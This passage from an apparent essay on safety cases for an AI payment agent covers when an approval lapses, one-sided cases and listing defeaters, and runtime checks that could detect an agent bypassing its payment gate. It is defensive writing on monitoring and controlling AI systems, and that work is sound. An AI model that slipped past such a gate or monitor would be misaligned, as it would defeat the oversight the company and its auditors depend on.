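If the applicant does nothing after a change of environment, the approval lapses. A change of any size counts if it affects the link between the evidence and the claim. In the running example, a complete redesign of the agent's monthly report may affect none of the four claims, while one new password for the bank's website could defeat the claim about the route.

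Giving the payment agent a new AI model changes the gate's environment but not the gate, so the company would have to show that the new agent's requests still reach the gate in the same form and that the agent has no other way to pay. A new version of the monitor is a change to the tool itself, so the company would need new outside tests.

The company could settle some of these questions in advance. Zietsman notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has makers of medical AI list the changes they may make later and the performance limits that would trigger a new submission. The payment company and its auditor could agree on a similar list.

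Zietsman acknowledges that aviation's rules for software do not work for AI systems, because the link between a model's requirements and its behaviour is statistical. Zietsman therefore proposes applying similar rules to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its instructions and policies, and requiring each document to state when it expires. Zietsman also promotes a framework for such documents, PromptQ, and relies on the same research programme for the finding that no existing AI rules contain these requirements. The rule about who bears the burden is useful whether or not that finding is right.

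### One-sided cases

A company that writes its own safety case starts with the conclusion it wants. If it leaves out a test that the monitor failed, the case could be misleading even if every item of evidence in it is genuine. A long, well-organised document can make this worse, because readers may mistake the amount of evidence for its strength.

One remedy is to record the findings that would defeat each claim, which engineers call defeaters, as the table for the payment agent does. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites earlier work on defeaters and on eliminative induction, which builds confidence by ruling out reasons for doubt. Suppose the company lists ten ways in which a thief might fool the monitor, and testers rule out seven. A case that records defeaters would also include the three that remain, which a one-sided case would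 omit. One of those three could be more likely than the other nine combined.

The company still chooses which defeaters to list, and it can choose weak ones or set generous limits. It should have an outsider write some of the defeaters, and it should commit to the limits before the results come in. Zietsman describes a related safeguard in aviation, where evidence about aircraft software has to survive review by someone who didn't produce it.

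The company can also check the claims while the system is running. Littlewood and Rushby recommend using simple monitors to check properties taken from the safety case, because the whole system can fail even when each component meets its own requirements. They describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. A faulty computer had stopped moving the fuel, and the aircraft's warning system discarded a separate low-fuel alarm because it accepted that alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. A check on how the fuel was distributed could have warned the crew much earlier. For the payment company, a similar check would compare the money that left the bank each day with the payments the gate had sent. This would detect a bypass even if nobody had thought of that route when writing the case.
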